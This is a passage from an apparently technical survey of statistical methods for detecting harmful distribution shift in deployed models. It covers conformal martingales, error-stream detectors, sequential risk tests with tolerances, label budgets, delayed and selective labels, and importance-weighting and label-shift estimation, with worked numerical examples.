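Scores based on residuals also partly answer the objection, because they may ignore a covariate shift that the model handles well, in which case no retraining is needed. The distance score isn't tied to the model's errors in this way, and it raised an alarm soonest in the wine experiment. But even residuals can change when only the mix of inputs does, because outcomes are harder to predict for some inputs than for others.

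### Weighted conformal martingales

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to prevent these alarms by changing the null hypothesis. Their null hypothesis allows the distribution of inputs to change, provided that P(y|x) stays the same and the monitor has correctly estimated the ratio w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x). They use the ratio to reweight the calibration cases, so that the new score is compared with the scores one would expect from the new mix of inputs:

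p = Σ w̃_i × [1 if v_i > v, u if v_i = v, otherwise 0].

Here v is the new case's score, and the v_i are the scores of the calibration cases and the new case itself. Each weight w̃_i is proportional to the estimated w(x_i), the weights add up to 1, and u is a random number that breaks ties. In regression, the scores are absolute residuals, so this method also needs labels.

Suppose half of the source patients are young and half are old, and a model makes large errors on 10% of the young and 40% of the old. The overall share of large errors is 25%. If 90% of new patients are young, the share falls to 13%, and an unweighted martingale will eventually raise an alarm. The weighted martingale counts each young calibration patient 1.8 times and each old one 0.2 times. The expected share of large errors is then 0.5 × 1.8 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 40% = 13%, which matches the new data, so there is no reason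 for an alarm.

WATCH runs two martingales side by side. The secondary one uses only the inputs, with a nearest-neighbour score. The main one starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale. When the secondary martingale passes a set threshold, WATCH begins to estimate w(x) with a domain classifier and updates the estimate as more data arrive. From then on, the main martingale uses the weighted p-values.

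An alarm from the main martingale then means either that P(y|x) has changed or that the reweighting has failed. Reweighting fails if the new inputs lie outside the range of the source data, since no calibration case resembles them. It can also fail if the classifier used to estimate w(x) is too simple. In a synthetic example, the researchers tried two classifiers on the same shift. The main martingale raised an alarm with logistic regression, which could not separate the old and new inputs, but not with a neural network.

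WATCH also uses the two martingales to suggest a cause. It reports an extreme covariate shift if both fire and a concept shift if only the main one does. This rule works in the experiments when only one kind of shift occurs, but it can mislead when several occur together. For example, an epidemic causes label shift, which usually changes both P(x) and P(y|x), so WATCH could report it as an extreme covariate shift. The secondary martingale may also stay low because it has too little data to detect a change in the inputs.

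One test of adaptation used a survey of medical spending with 107 features and shifted the data towards younger, better-educated people after 500 of 3,000 observations. The model's 90% prediction intervals covered the true value more often after the shift. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale still crossed its alarm threshold, while the weighted version stayed below it, narrowed the intervals and kept their coverage near 90%.

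For harmful concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues compared their method with the procedures of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which track how often the intervals miss. The table shows the average delay, measured in observations. The first two methods limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm to 1%, and the last two have a guaranteed average run length of 20,000.

| Data set | Weighted martingale | Sequential test of the miss rate | Shiryaev–Roberts on weighted martingale | Change detection on the miss rate |
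|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductivity | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted martingale detected change more than three times as fast as the sequential test on every data set. The ordinary conformal martingale was just as fast, so the advantage comes from betting on conformal p-values rather than from the weights. When the methods instead had to guarantee a run length, the conformal method was clearly faster only on the superconductivity data, with no real difference on bike sharing, but it needed far less computation, at under a second per run against more than a minute. The miss-rate methods test for an increase in one type of error, while the martingales can respond to any change in the distribution of the scores.

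With mildly corrupted images, weighting reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 on MNIST and from 34.3 to 12.2 on CIFAR-10, although the paper doesn't report how many opportunities for an alarm there were. Missed alarms rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.9 on MNIST and from 5.9 to 6.6 on CIFAR-10. At the most severe corruption level on CIFAR-10, weighting shortened the delay from 170 observations to 130.

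The false alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Ville's inequality requires fair bets at every step. Early versions of the paper wrongly claimed that weighted p-values were independent for any data distribution. In a counterexample found later, with three observations, a gambler who looks at the second p-value can make an average profit of 8.3% on the third even though the null hypothesis is true. The corrected theorem adds a condition that rules this out, and the covariate shift hypothesis meets it. But after adaptation begins, the software compares all new cases with one fixed calibration set, which can make the p-values depend on each other. According to the paper, the guarantee then needs a fresh calibration set for each case, or one large enough to match the true distribution of scores. It also needs exact weights, but the system has to estimate them.

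Prinster and colleagues count a shift as harmful if the adapted intervals no longer have exactly the stated coverage at some level, whether they cover too little or too much. This definition has no tolerance, so even a small concept shift that makes the labels easier to predict will set off the alarm if it lasts long enough. A shift towards harder inputs may not set it off. If 90% of the new patients in the earlier example are old, the share of large errors rises from 25% to 37%. The reweighted calibration set predicts exactly that share, so the martingale stays low, and the intervals become wider but keep their coverage. Anyone who relies on the model's point predictions is still worse off.

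## Testing for harm when true labels arrive

Once a case's true label arrives, the monitor can compute the model's loss on that case. The 0–1 loss is one if the model was wrong and zero if it was right, so its average is the error rate. A rise in the error rate is harm by definition, and measuring it requires no assumption about the type of shift. The remaining difficulties are telling a real rise from chance variation and getting enough labels.

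### Detectors that watch the error stream

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, dates from 2004. Its designers had in mind a model that keeps learning from the stream, so its error rate should fall for as long as the distribution stays the same. Let p_i be the share of mistakes among the first i labelled cases, and let s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i) be its estimated standard deviation. DDM stores the values of both at the point where p_i + s_i was lowest, p_min and s_min, and reacts when

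p_i + s_i > p_min + k × s_min.

By default, scikit-multiflow's Python class *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM* uses k = 2 for a warning and k = 3 for an alarm, and does not react before 30 cases. After an alarm, the usual response is to train a new model on the cases stored since the warning and restart the counts.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 cases and 20% from then on. If mistakes arrive at exactly these rates and the lowest point comes just before the change, DDM raises an alarm about 240 cases after the change. If the change comes after 10,000 cases instead, the alarm takes about 640 cases, because p_i is an average over all cases since the last restart and rises more slowly when more of them came before the change.

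The rule's three-standard-deviation threshold doesn't control the false alarm rate, because the rule checks after every case and compares the current value with the lowest one so far. A model with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of getting its first 30 cases right. If it does, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next mistake sets off the alarm. A later variant replaces p_i with an average that gives recent cases more weight and chooses the threshold so that false alarms come at a set average interval, such as every 5,000 cases.

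ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, compares the recent part of the stream with the older part. It keeps a window of past losses and, as new ones arrive, considers ways to split the window into n₀ older and n₁ newer losses. If the two averages differ by at least

ε_cut = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it reports a change and drops the older part. In the example above, with δ = 0.002, this formula requires about 4,200 new cases after 1,000 good ones, but only about 920 after 10,000 good ones. A long quiet period helps ADWIN because it gives a more precise estimate of the old error rate. Common implementations use a formula that takes the variance of the losses into account and needs fewer cases.

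If the average loss hasn't changed, the probability that ADWIN makes a false cut at any one step is at most δ. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the probability of ever making a false cut, but the formula is conservative, so the false-cut rate is usually well below δ.

Neither DDM nor ADWIN has a setting for how much the error rate may rise before an alarm. After 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, a permanent rise to 11% would eventually set off DDM. ADWIN also reacts when the model improves. This is reasonable if the response to an alarm is easy retraining, but less so if an alarm takes a medical model out of service.

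### A test for harm with a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test whose null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance:

R̄_t ≤ R_S + ε_tol for every t.

The user chooses a bounded loss, the tolerance and a limit δ on the probability of ever giving a false alarm. The user also divides this limit into two parts, δ_S + δ_T = δ, usually equal. The test has three steps:

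1. From a fixed set of labelled source cases that the developer kept out of training, compute an upper confidence bound U_S on the source risk, so that R_S > U_S with probability at most δ_S.
2. As target labels arrive, singly or in batches, update a lower confidence bound L_t on the running risk. This bound must come from a confidence sequence, so that the probability that L_t ever exceeds R̄_t is at most δ_T.
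3. Raise the alarm as soon as L_t > U_S + ε_tol.

To see why the false alarm rate holds at all times, suppose that the null hypothesis is true and that both bounds are correct. Then

L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U_S + ε_tol

for every t, and the alarm never sounds. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the bounds to fail. The source bound fails with probability at most δ_S and the target bound ever fails with probability at most δ_T, so the probability of a false alarm at any time is at most δ. The two failures don't have to be independent. The source bound needs to hold only once, because the monitor computes it once and never updates it.

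For a relative tolerance, the alarm condition becomes L_t > (1 + ε_tol) U_S, and the same argument applies. If the limit on the risk is fixed, all of δ can go to the target bound.

### Which bounds allow drift

The simplest bound is Hoeffding's, which adds √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n)) to the average loss of n source cases. It allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. The errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time have a variance of only 0.09, so bounds that adapt to the observed variance are tighter.

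One of these, the betting bound, uses the construction from the last section. For each candidate value m of the risk, a gambler bets that the true risk is higher. After losses Z_1, …, Z_t, the wealth is

K_t(m) = Π (1 + λ_i (Z_i − m)),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ_i from earlier losses only, and keeps it low enough that the wealth can't become negative. The lower bound L_t is the smallest m for which the wealth has not yet reached 1/δ_T.

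These bets are fair only if every case has the same expected loss. Suppose the risk is 5% for the first 1,000 cases and 15% for the next 1,000. A gambler who bets against m = 10% only in the second half, with a well-chosen stake, would typically multiply the starting wealth by about 200,000. The betting bound would then rule out 10%, even though the running risk never exceeded 10%.

Howard and colleagues' conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound avoids this problem because it limits the distance between the average loss and the average of the expected losses, however the expected losses change. Its margin depends on V_t = Σ(Z_i − Ẑ_i)², where Ẑ_i is a prediction of the next loss, such as the average so far. The margin has no simple formula, so software computes it numerically. Of the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas compared, it was the only one valid for the running risk under drift.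 It sacrifices little tightness, since in their simulation the betting bound was generally tighter only with few labels.

### Simulated shifts

The main simulation uses the two-class example with centres at ±1, but class 1 has a source share of 0.25 instead of 0.7. The best classifier on this source has an error rate of 12.7%, which rises by about 2.7 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of class 1. If a rise in error of up to five points is tolerated, the shift becomes harmful when the share passes about 0.44.

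Podkopaev and Ramdas computed the source bound from 1,000 cases and tried 20 target shares between 0.1 and 0.9. For each share, they drew 2,000 target cases in batches of 50 and repeated this 250 times. Tests based on variance-adaptive bounds had more power than the one based on Hoeffding's inequality, and the test based on the betting bound had the most. Shifts that did more harm took fewer labels to detect.

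With 1,000 source cases, the variance-adaptive bound on the source risk is about 2.5 points above the estimate. The alarm threshold is therefore typically about 12.7 + 2.5 + 5 = 20.2%, and the target error doesn't reach that level until the share of class 1 is about 0.53. Shifts to a share between 0.44 and 0.53 are harmful by definition, but the test will usually miss them however many target labels arrive, because L_t approaches the true target risk, which is below the threshold. A larger source sample reduces the 2.5-point margin, but halving it takes about four times as many source labels.

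In a second simulation, the share of class 1 rose by 0.1 after every 200 cases, from 0.25 to 0.85. The test consistently detected the harmful rise in the running risk. The current risk passed the tolerance after 400 cases, but the running risk passed it only after about 945.

The researchers also ran conformal test martingales, the detectors from the last section that bet on ranks, on the same problem. When the share was 0.75 from the first case, the martingales didn't grow, because a stream that has already shifted and then stays the same is exchangeable. When 100 unshifted cases came first, the martingales detected the change in only a small fraction of 50 runs. They also behaved much the same under slow drifts from 0.1 to 0.45 and from 0.5 to 0.85, although only the second was harmful. The first test is a little unfair, since Vovk and colleagues begin with a calibration set of source cases,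 which would expose a shift that was there from the start. The result for slow drifts is a stronger objection, because the martingales test for departures from exchangeability, whether or not these are harmful.

### Experiments on altered images

Among the altered digits of MNIST-C, only translation, which moves the digit within the frame, was consistently harmful. The researchers tested for a ten-point rise in error, supplying labelled images in batches of 50 and repeating each test 50 times. They used the betting bound for the source and, for the target, the bound that allows drift. Clean digits showed no loss of performance. The network had learned from digits in their usual positions, without the shifted copies that developers often add to training data, and earlier work had found that such networks tend to fail on translated digits.

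The other experiment used images with three strengths of fog from CIFAR-10-C, a set of altered CIFAR-10 photographs. A wrapper turned the probabilities from a network with about 80.5% accuracy into sets of labels. A set includes a label if the more probable labels have a total probability of at most λ. The researchers used 1,000 images to choose λ so that, with 95% confidence, the sets would miss the true label at most 10% of the time. They used another 1,000 for the source bound and the rest for the target stream. The tolerance was five points.

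Only the heaviest fog consistently set off the alarm. With a target miss rate of 5% instead, the prediction sets were larger and the fog did less damage, but the heaviest fog was still harmful. Fog also made the sets larger, so a user would lose precision even where coverage stayed within the tolerance, and a test of the miss rate can't detect that loss.

These experiments show that the test separates large rises in risk from small ones. They provide weaker evidence about rises just above the tolerance, where the test may fail to raise an alarm only because there were too few labels.

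### Changes that come late

This test also reacts slowly after a long quiet period, because it relies on the running risk. If a model has an error rate of 10% for the first 10,000 labelled cases and 30% afterwards, the running risk exceeds a tolerance of five points only after another 3,333 cases, and the test needs even more because of its margins.

The backward confidence sequences of Shekhar and Ramdas avoid most of this delay. Each time a label arrives, their detector works back from the latest loss, computing a lower bound on the risk from the last 10 losses, the last 100 and every other number of recent losses. All these bounds hold simultaneously with a stated probability. The detector also keeps the lowest upper bound so far from the ordinary forward sequence. It raises an alarm if any backward lower bound exceeds that upper bound.

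A stretch that begins at the change contains only new cases, so old cases no longer dilute the recent ones. A long period without change even helps, because it tightens the upper bound on the old risk. After some number of new cases, the widths of the two intervals add up to less than the change in risk. If the forward sequence is correct, the expected delay is at most about three times that number, and this limit doesn't grow when the change comes later.

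As published, the version for harmful shifts reacts to any rise in risk, but adding ε_tol to the upper bound gives it a tolerance. To guarantee an average run length of about 20,000, α must be 1/40,000. For losses between 0 and 1, the interval formula from the last section applies with half the margin. In the example, the modified detector needs about 560 new cases instead of more than 3,333. However, it guarantees only an average run length, which is weaker than Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee.

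In simulations, the average detection delay grew in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas also estimate when the change began, which can help an engineer decide which predictions to review. Their estimate is the point where the forward and backward intervals are furthest apart. It was accurate in their experiments but has no guarantee.

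Each new label requires a new backward sequence, so the total computing time usually grows with at least the square of the number of labels. Running the backward check once per batch reduces the computing time. Starting the forward sequence with the held-out source cases also lets the detector find a shift that was present from the beginning.

### How many labels a test needs

For a single check at a fixed sample size, Hoeffding's inequality gives

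n = ln(1/δ) / (2 × margin²).

A one-sided margin of five points at 95% confidence requires ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600 labels. A team that can label 20 cases a day would need a month. The table compares this with the usual normal approximation, which accounts for the smaller variance of a model with a 10% error rate, but its confidence level is only approximate.

| One-sided margin at 95% confidence | Labels by Hoeffding's inequality | Labels by normal approximation, 10% error |
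|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 600 | 100 |
| 2 points | 3,700 | 610 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 2,400 |

The source and target margins must together fit within the amount by which the rise in risk exceeds the tolerance. If the risk has risen by ten points and the tolerance is five, the two margins can total at most five points. If each is 2.5 points, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,400 labels from each distribution. Continuous checking requires more labels. In the earlier example with normally distributed data, it roughly doubled the margin at 1,000 observations, and making up for that would take about four times as many labels.

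### Combining a few true labels with many model-made ones

Inputs without labels are usually plentiful, and another model can often guess their labels. Zhang and colleagues use such guesses in a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring. At each step, the monitor has n cases with true labels and N cases without. A helper model, which may be a larger model or even the deployed model itself, supplies a label for every case. The estimate of the current risk is

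R̂ = average true loss on the n labelled cases + η × (average helper loss on the N unlabelled cases − average helper loss on the n labelled cases).

The helper loss is the loss the deployed model would have if the helper's labels were correct, and η controls how much the estimate relies on the helper.

Suppose η = 1 and the deployed model is wrong on 11% of the labelled cases. Its error rate measured against the helper's labels is 6% on these cases and 8% on the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample seems to contain too few difficult cases, so the estimate rises to 11% + (8% − 6%) = 13%. If the helper underestimates the error by the same amount in both groups, its bias cancels.

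If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, the two helper averages have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the helper is. The rest of the procedure follows Podkopaev and Ramdas. It computes an upper bound on the source risk and a lower confidence sequence for the running risk that allows drift, and it raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The probability of ever giving a false alarm is still at most δ_S + δ_T. The paper describes this guarantee as free of assumptions, but the guarantee requires independent data and a labelled sample that represents the current inputs, though it assumes nothing about the helper or the form of the shift.

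What a poor helper can spoil is the speed of detection. With the best choice of η, the variance of the estimate is

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

times the variance from the true labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the true loss and the helper loss. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 60%, which is worth as much as having 2.5 times as many labels. A correlation of 0.5 is worth only 1.3 times as many.

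The gain in detection speed is smaller than these figures suggest. The new estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, so the monitor has to rescale it before applying a bound for numbers between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the range is three times as wide. The helper speeds up detection only if the lower variance outweighs this penalty. The method therefore adjusts η to the helper's performance over the previous 60 steps. It must not use the current step's data, because that could bias the estimate.

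In the experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the total false alarm limit was a generous 25%. The first task was image classification with gradually increasing noise. The true running risk passed its allowed limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 800. The new method therefore needed about 40 fewer true labels, but its helper had to label more than 11,000 images. When the deployed model served as its own helper and the loss was the Brier score, the new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the test with only true labels at about step 790.

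The second task was to monitor a small language model that answers questions. From step 200, the stream included harder questions, and the risk passed the limit at step 280. The test that used only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The table gives the average step at which the new method raised an alarm with different language models as helpers.

| Helper | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted |
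|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest helper saved almost nothing with a fixed η. The best one, with an adjusted η, saved about 80 labels and shortened the delay after step 280 by about a third. In further tests with inaccurate helpers, the fixed version could be slower than using true labels alone, while the adjusted version was about as fast. These savings are useful where an expert has to provide each label, but the number of labels needed stays within the same order of magnitude.

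The method suits settings where true labels arrive on a schedule. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to a radio receiver, which can check its decoder against known symbols the transmitter sends for this purpose. Each block of data contained one known symbol for monitoring and 32 symbols unknown to the receiver, and the combined estimate again gave earlier alarms on average. If some steps have no true labels, the researchers use a label-free bound for those steps, and the guarantee then depends on that bound's assumptions.

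### Labelling the inputs that look most like the target

Another way to save labels is to choose which inputs to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the domain classifier for this. When it detects a shift, an expert labels the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target. If the deployed model does much worse on these inputs than on source data, the shift is probably harmful.

In their experiments with simulated shifts, this check separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. When they rotated, moved and enlarged a growing share of MNIST digits, the model's accuracy on the selected images differed clearly from its accuracy on the source data, and so did its true accuracy on the target data. They report that they could approximate the target accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were cases in the sample. They acknowledge that access to someone who can label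 cases correctly is a strong assumption.

The selected cases are not a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them can be a poor estimate of its accuracy on the target data as a whole. Suppose 10% of target images are blurred, and a model is wrong on 60% of the blurred images and 5% of the others. Its target error is 10.5%, but if the domain classifier ranks the blurred images first, the error on the selected cases will be about 60%. The check correctly detects a problem but overstates the target error nearly sixfold.

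It can also miss a harmful shift. Suppose 20% of a hospital's images carry a new logo, which doesn't affect the model, and another 20% come from a noisy scanner that raises the error from 5% to 45%. The overall error rises from 5% to 13%. The logo is easier to recognize than the noise, so the top of the ranking may consist entirely of images with the logo, on which the error is still 5%.

A random sample of the size Rabanser and colleagues have in mind gives only a rough estimate of the risk. With 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than cases, 10,000 cases would get 10 to 100 labels, and even 100 labels leave a Hoeffding margin of about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence. Targeted labels are most useful for finding a fault, but a random sample is safer for deciding about the overall risk. A team can divide its labels between the two, as long as it keeps the targeted ones out of the risk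 estimate or weights them by their known chance of selection.

### Labels that arrive late

The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas also works when labels arrive late and in batches. The monitor updates its lower bound with each batch, and the false alarm guarantee still holds. However, an alarm applies to the predictions that the labels belong to, which may be old. If a lender learns after a year whether a customer has defaulted, this month's test measures the model's performance on last year's applicants. Better statistics can shorten the wait for evidence once labels begin to arrive, but the lender must still wait a year for the labels themselves.

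The delay causes a further problem if it depends on the outcome. Suppose 5% of the loans from one month will default within a year. After six months, the lender knows which customers have already defaulted but can't yet count any other loan as repaid. If it passes outcomes to the monitor as soon as it knows them, the first labels from every month will all be defaults. Since the model predicted that these customers would repay, its error rate will appear to be 100%. The lender should instead wait until all loans from a month have reached the same age, such as one year, and then pass their outcomes to the monitor together.

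An earlier signal, such as a missed payment within three months, shortens the wait. But the monitor then measures how well the model's predictions match missed payments rather than defaults, and this can change even if the number of eventual defaults stays the same.

### Labels for selected cases only

Some labels never arrive. A lender observes repayment only for the loans it approved, and a hospital may order a biopsy only if the model reports a suspicious image. If a share a of cases receive labels, the overall risk is

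R_T = a × (risk among labelled cases) + (1 − a) × (risk among unlabelled cases).

Suppose the lender approves 70% of applicants and the model is wrong about 6% of those approved. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the overall error could be anywhere from 4.2%, if every rejection was right, to 34.2%, if every rejection was wrong. More labels from approved customers don't narrow this range. When the model's prediction decides who is approved, the lender can see which approved customers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

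A change in the selection rule can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose a lender approves equal numbers of low-risk and medium-risk customers, and 2% of the first group and 10% of the second default, for an overall rate of 6%. The lender then stops lending to the medium-risk group, just as a recession doubles the default rate in both groups. The observed rate falls from 6% to 4%. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate would record an improvement, while separate figures for each risk group would show that the low-risk rate had doubled.

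Model-made labels don't solve this problem. In prediction-powered monitoring, the true labels correct the helper's bias, but here they can do so only for approved applicants. Suppose the helper correctly estimates an error of 6% among approved applicants, but estimates 10% among rejected applicants when the true figure is 30%. With η = 1, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 10% = 7.2%, while the true risk is 13.2%. The correction is zero because the helper's estimate is right for the labelled cases.

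The lender can restrict its claim to approved customers, for whom the sequential test remains valid. To learn about everyone, it has to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, and accept some extra defaults. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single check at 95% confidence needs about 150 of these approvals for a ten-point margin on the rejected applicants' error. Those applicants make up only 30% of the total, so this adds three points to the margin on the overall risk. A hospital can similarly send a random sample of patients with negative results for further tests.

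## Estimating error without labels by assuming the type of shift

When labels arrive too late or never, a monitor can still estimate the target risk if one part of the joint distribution has stayed the same. Under covariate shift that part is P(y|x), and under label shift it is P(x|y). Each assumption gives a formula that needs only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Using the formula for the wrong type of shift can make the estimated risk fall when the actual risk has risen.

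### Reweighting the source data under covariate shift

Let w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), the ratio of the target density of an input to its source density. If P(y|x) is the same in both distributions, then

R_T = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) P(y|x) p_T(x) dx = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) P(y|x) w(x) p_S(x) dx = E_S[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The target risk is therefore the average source loss after each loss is multiplied by w(x). A monitor can estimate it by computing the loss on n held-out source cases, multiplying each loss by its weight and taking the mean.

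Shimodaira proposed these weights for training in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). With enough data, training requires them only if the chosen family of models can't represent the true relation between inputs and labels. Estimating the error requires them in either case, because the mix of easy and hard inputs has changed. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007), Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proved that if the weights are finite and known, weighted cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target risk, whatever the loss, model or training method.

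### Weights from a domain classifier

In practice the monitor has to estimate the weights. It could estimate the two densities separately and divide them, but this works badly with many features. A domain classifier gives the ratio directly. Let c(x) be its predicted probability that an input x comes from the target, after training on n_S source and n_T target inputs. By Bayes' rule, c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = n_T p_T(x) / (n_S p_S(x)), so

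w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses this formula. The first factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 8,000 source and 2,000 target inputs and no shift, c(x) should be 0.2 everywhere, so w(x) = 4 × 0.25 = 1. Without the correction, every weight would be 0.25, and the estimated error would be a quarter of the true error. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n also fixes this, because any constant factor cancels.

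The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out, but it does have to be calibrated. If it outputs 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.9, the odds are 99 instead of 9 and the weight is 11 times too large.

### How many cases the weighted sample is worth

Suppose the losses are independent and have the same variance σ² whatever their weights. The weighted average Σw_iℓ_i / Σw_i has variance σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)², and an ordinary average of m losses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

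n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i².

Suppose an unusual kind of input makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target. Its weight is 50, and the weight of every other input is about 0.5. A source sample of 1,000 cases with 10 unusual ones has an effective size of only about 40. If the model is wrong on 30% of the unusual inputs and 10% of the others, its target error is 20%. But each mistake on the 10 unusual cases adds five percentage points to the estimate. The sample has a 15% chance of including at most one such mistake, which would put the estimate at about 10% or lower, and a 15% chance of including five or more, which would put it at about 30% or higher. A random sample of 40 labeled target cases would be about as informative and would not depend on the covariate shift assumption.

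For large samples, n_eff is about n / E_S[w²]. If a normally distributed feature moves by δ standard deviations and keeps its variance, E_S[w²] = exp(δ²). For independent features, these values multiply, so if 20 features each move by only half a standard deviation, E_S[w²] = exp(5) ≈ 148. With 1,000 source cases, n_eff is then about seven, which makes the weighted estimate useless.

The expected squared weight can be infinite, for example when the variance of a normal feature at least doubles. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that a classifier trained with such weights will not converge. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the density ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly. Even a small shift in the mean of a normal feature makes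 the ratio unbounded, and the exact ratio is rarely known in deployment.

A small effective sample can be enough for a simple task. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve from 150 training points centred at 1, with test points centred at 2. The formula above gives an effective sample size of about ten. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training data. Ordinary cross-validation led to an average test error of 0.356, weighted cross-validation to 0.077, and the best possible weighting to 0.069. The results were similar when they estimated the densities from data.

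Two common remedies for heavy weights are to cap them or to flatten them, which means replacing w with w^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. In the example with unusual inputs, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 600. But the unusual inputs then receive only 9% of the total weight instead of 50%, so the estimated error averages 11.8% instead of the true 20%. Some bias may be acceptable in training in exchange for stability, but a monitor that flattens its weights may miss the cases that cause harm.

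### Inputs that the source never covered

The weight would have to be infinite where the source density is zero and the target density isn't, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. There are no source cases in that region, so the weighted average leaves it out.

Suppose 20% of target inputs come from such a region and the model's error on the other 80% is 5%. The weighted mean gives an error of 4%, or 5% after dividing by the sum of the weights. The true error could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. Accurate weights average 0.8 over the source instead of 1, which is a warning sign, but dividing by their sum removes it. The monitor should therefore also report separately how many target inputs the domain classifier assigns to the target with near certainty.

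Tasche observes that the formal condition rules out only inputs with zero probability on the source. An input with a source probability of one in a million satisfies the condition, but a sample of 10,000 cases will probably not contain it, so the practical result is the same as if it were impossible.

### The confusion-matrix method for label shift

Under label shift, a fixed model makes the same errors within each class as before, so only the shares of the classes are unknown. For a prediction ŷ,

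P_T(ŷ = i) = Σ_j P_S(ŷ = i | y = j) P_T(y = j).

The left side is the share of target cases for which the model predicts class i, which we can measure without labels. The conditional probabilities come from the confusion matrix on held-out source data. This leaves one linear equation per class, and the unknowns are each class's share of the target data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, gave error bounds for the method and showed that it works with inaccurate or uncalibrated models. Epidemiologists had used an early form of it in 1966.

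With two classes, the solution is

true share of positives = (share of positive predictions + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the fraction of positive cases that the model detects, and specificity is the fraction of negative cases that it correctly calls negative. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8 and 10% of source cases are positive. The model then predicts "positive" for 27% of source cases. If the figure rises to 55% in use, the estimated true share is (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.5. Accuracy is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85%, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 81% on the source. A test on the model's outputs would fire, but this shift helps the model, because positive cases are the ones it classifies best.

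The smaller the denominator, the less precise the estimated share. With 1,000 target cases, the share of positive predictions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which becomes 2.2 points after division by 0.7. For a poor model with a denominator of 0.1, it would be about 16 points. An error in the share has less effect on the estimated accuracy, because it is multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and specificity. In the example, an error of 2.2 points in the share changes the accuracy by only 0.2 points. The source data also limit precision, because a sample of 1,000 contains only about 100 positive cases for estimating sensitivity.

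With more classes, the method needs source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. If the model never predicts some rare class, Lipton and colleagues suggest using average probabilities instead of hard predictions, or merging classes. In their experiments on MNIST, the method recovered the class weights more accurately than an older kernel method, which became too slow beyond about 8,000 cases. They created the shifts by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that the method's assumption held.

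### The expectation-maximization method

Hard predictions discard information, since a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. The method that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002) uses the probabilities themselves. It starts with the source shares as its guess for the target shares and then repeats two steps:

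1. For every target case, multiply the model's probability of each class by the guessed target share divided by the source share, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target cases to get the next guess.

Suppose the source data has two classes in equal shares, and a calibrated model gives every case a probability of class 1 of either 0.8 or 0.2. In the new data, 68% of cases get 0.8. The estimated share of class 1 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.608, 0.675 and 0.716 over the next three rounds, and converges to 0.8. Each round increases the likelihood of the new data under the model until it reaches a maximum.

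Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class, applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases and averaged the estimates over ten runs.

| True share of class 1 | Expectation-maximization | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
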